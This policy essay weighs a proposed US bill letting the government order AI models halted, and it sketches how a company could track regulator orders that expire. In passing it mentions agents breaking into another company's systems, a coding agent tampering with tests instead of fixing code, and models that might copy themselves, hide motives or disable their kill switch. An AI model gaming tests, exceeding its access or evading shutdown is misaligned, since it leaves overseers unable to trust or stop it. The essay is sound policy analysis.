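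The main argument for letting the government order a halt is that a company may not stop its model in time, because other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million a day and has a 2% chance of causing $2 billion in damage tomorrow. Halting it for the day would forgo $10 million but avoid $40 million in expected damage. If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, however, its own expected loss is $4 million, so it does better by keeping the model running. The bill announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would let the secretary decide instead.

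The best argument against relying on government halt orders is that a government usually learns of a danger later than the company does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials would not have known whom to order to stop, because OpenAI took four days to trace the agents. A government order is therefore a poor defence against an attack that lasts minutes. Companies also sometimes stop voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer. An order is more useful in a slower dispute, when the evidence is available but the company and the government disagree about what it means. A company's revenue is also most likely to affect its judgment in such a dispute.

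Critics, including Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who generally favours lighter regulation, fear that officials would misuse the power. An official could halt a model to punish a company that had criticized the government, or to help a rival. The wording of H.R. 9917 partly supports this fear. A coding agent that tampers with a test instead of fixing the program is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so a hostile official could call almost any widely used model out of control. The order must be proportionate, but the company has to obey before a court decides whether it is.

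Supporters can answer that the government already stops models with less procedure than the bill provides. It used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing its reasons. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request that summer, though Perez notes that it complied under protest and that the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. The bill would at least require a stated kind of incident, a report to Congress and a route to court. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks defeating the bill would free companies from government orders. But H.R. 9917 doesn't make its procedure the only one, so officials could still use export controls to avoid it. A bill meant to restrain the government's power to stop models should bar that use in the emergencies it covers.

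Thierer also worries that companies and the public would treat a model as safe because it has a mandatory switch. ISO 13850 guards against the same mistake in factories by treating the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards. Supporters can reply that a required switch is better than none, and that regular tests would keep it from becoming a formality. That reply works for California's recommendations, which would have independent verifiers test the procedures. But H.R. 9917 requires the department to verify a shutdown only after it has ordered one, so a company could go years without showing that its switch works.

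Another objection is that no single switch can reach a system spread over many companies' computers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that capable models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. The bill's supporters don't claim to offer a single switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out each order and the department would get no direct access to the developer's servers. A developer's halt can be useful without reaching everything, since an agent that loses its model can finish what it has begun but can't plan anything new.

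That answer fails for a model whose developer has let others download it, because the copies can run without the developer. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at each site where somebody can interrupt it, and an emergency power that extends to the servers and networks on which agents run. This covers more cases, but misusing the power would be more dangerous, because shutting down a data centre also stops the work of everyone else who rents space there.

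Lawler prefers standards to pauses for a different reason. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, he said "A pause is not a safeguard", because a moratorium doesn't list the agents already at work in a hospital. He was criticizing states that have paused construction of AI infrastructure, but the point also applies to a government halt, because the hospital still has to find and stop its agents itself.

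On balance, there is a good case for requiring large developers to have a working halt and to prove regularly that it works. A government power to order a halt is harder to defend, but a narrow one seems justified for serious harm to third parties if officials must state their evidence, a court can review the order quickly, and the order expires.

### When a government order expires

One way to keep a government order from lasting indefinitely is to make it expire unless the government renews it. This seems to conflict with the rule that a halt must never lapse on its own, since a timer would end an order from the Homeland Security secretary but may not clear H-1042.

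An order legally requires a company to keep a system halted, while the halt itself is the company's own record. When the order expires, the legal duty ends, but the record stays in force until authorized people clear it.

Suppose a regulator orders the shop to halt its refund agent for 14 days from March 3. The shop adds a separate halt, H-1044, with the order's number as the reason. The safety officer's own halt, H-1042, is still active. The possible combinations are:

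| Regulator's order | The shop's halts | May the agent work? |
|---|---|---|
| In force | One or more active | No |
| In force | Staff have wrongly cleared them all | The gateway would allow it after a resume, but the shop would be breaking the law |
| Expired | One or more active | No |
| Expired | Staff have properly cleared them all | Yes, once somebody resumes it |

To prevent the dangerous case in the second row, the clearing service should block any clear of H-1044 until the shop's lawyer has recorded that the order has ended and attached the document that proves it. Even with the lawyer's entry, two people still have to sign the clear.

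When the order expires on March 17, the service sends the clearers a reminder but changes nothing. If they agree that the regulator's concern has been met, they clear H-1044, but the agent stays halted because of H-1042. If the regulator renews the order on March 16, the shop updates the record with the new date, which invalidates any approval signed against the older version.

The different treatment makes sense because the shop loses money every day its agent is halted, which gives it a constant reason to review its own halt. A regulator has no such loss and may prefer not to admit that its order was unnecessary. An expiry date makes the regulator look at the evidence again. Similarly, a temporary restraining order that a US federal judge issues without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension.

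If an order expires because the regulator's staff miss the renewal date, a company that never believed in the danger can clear its halts the same afternoon. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the company to give the regulator, say, three working days' notice before resuming a system that was under an order, so that the regulator has time to renew it late. The regulator would still have to justify the renewal, and the company would still have to sign the clear.
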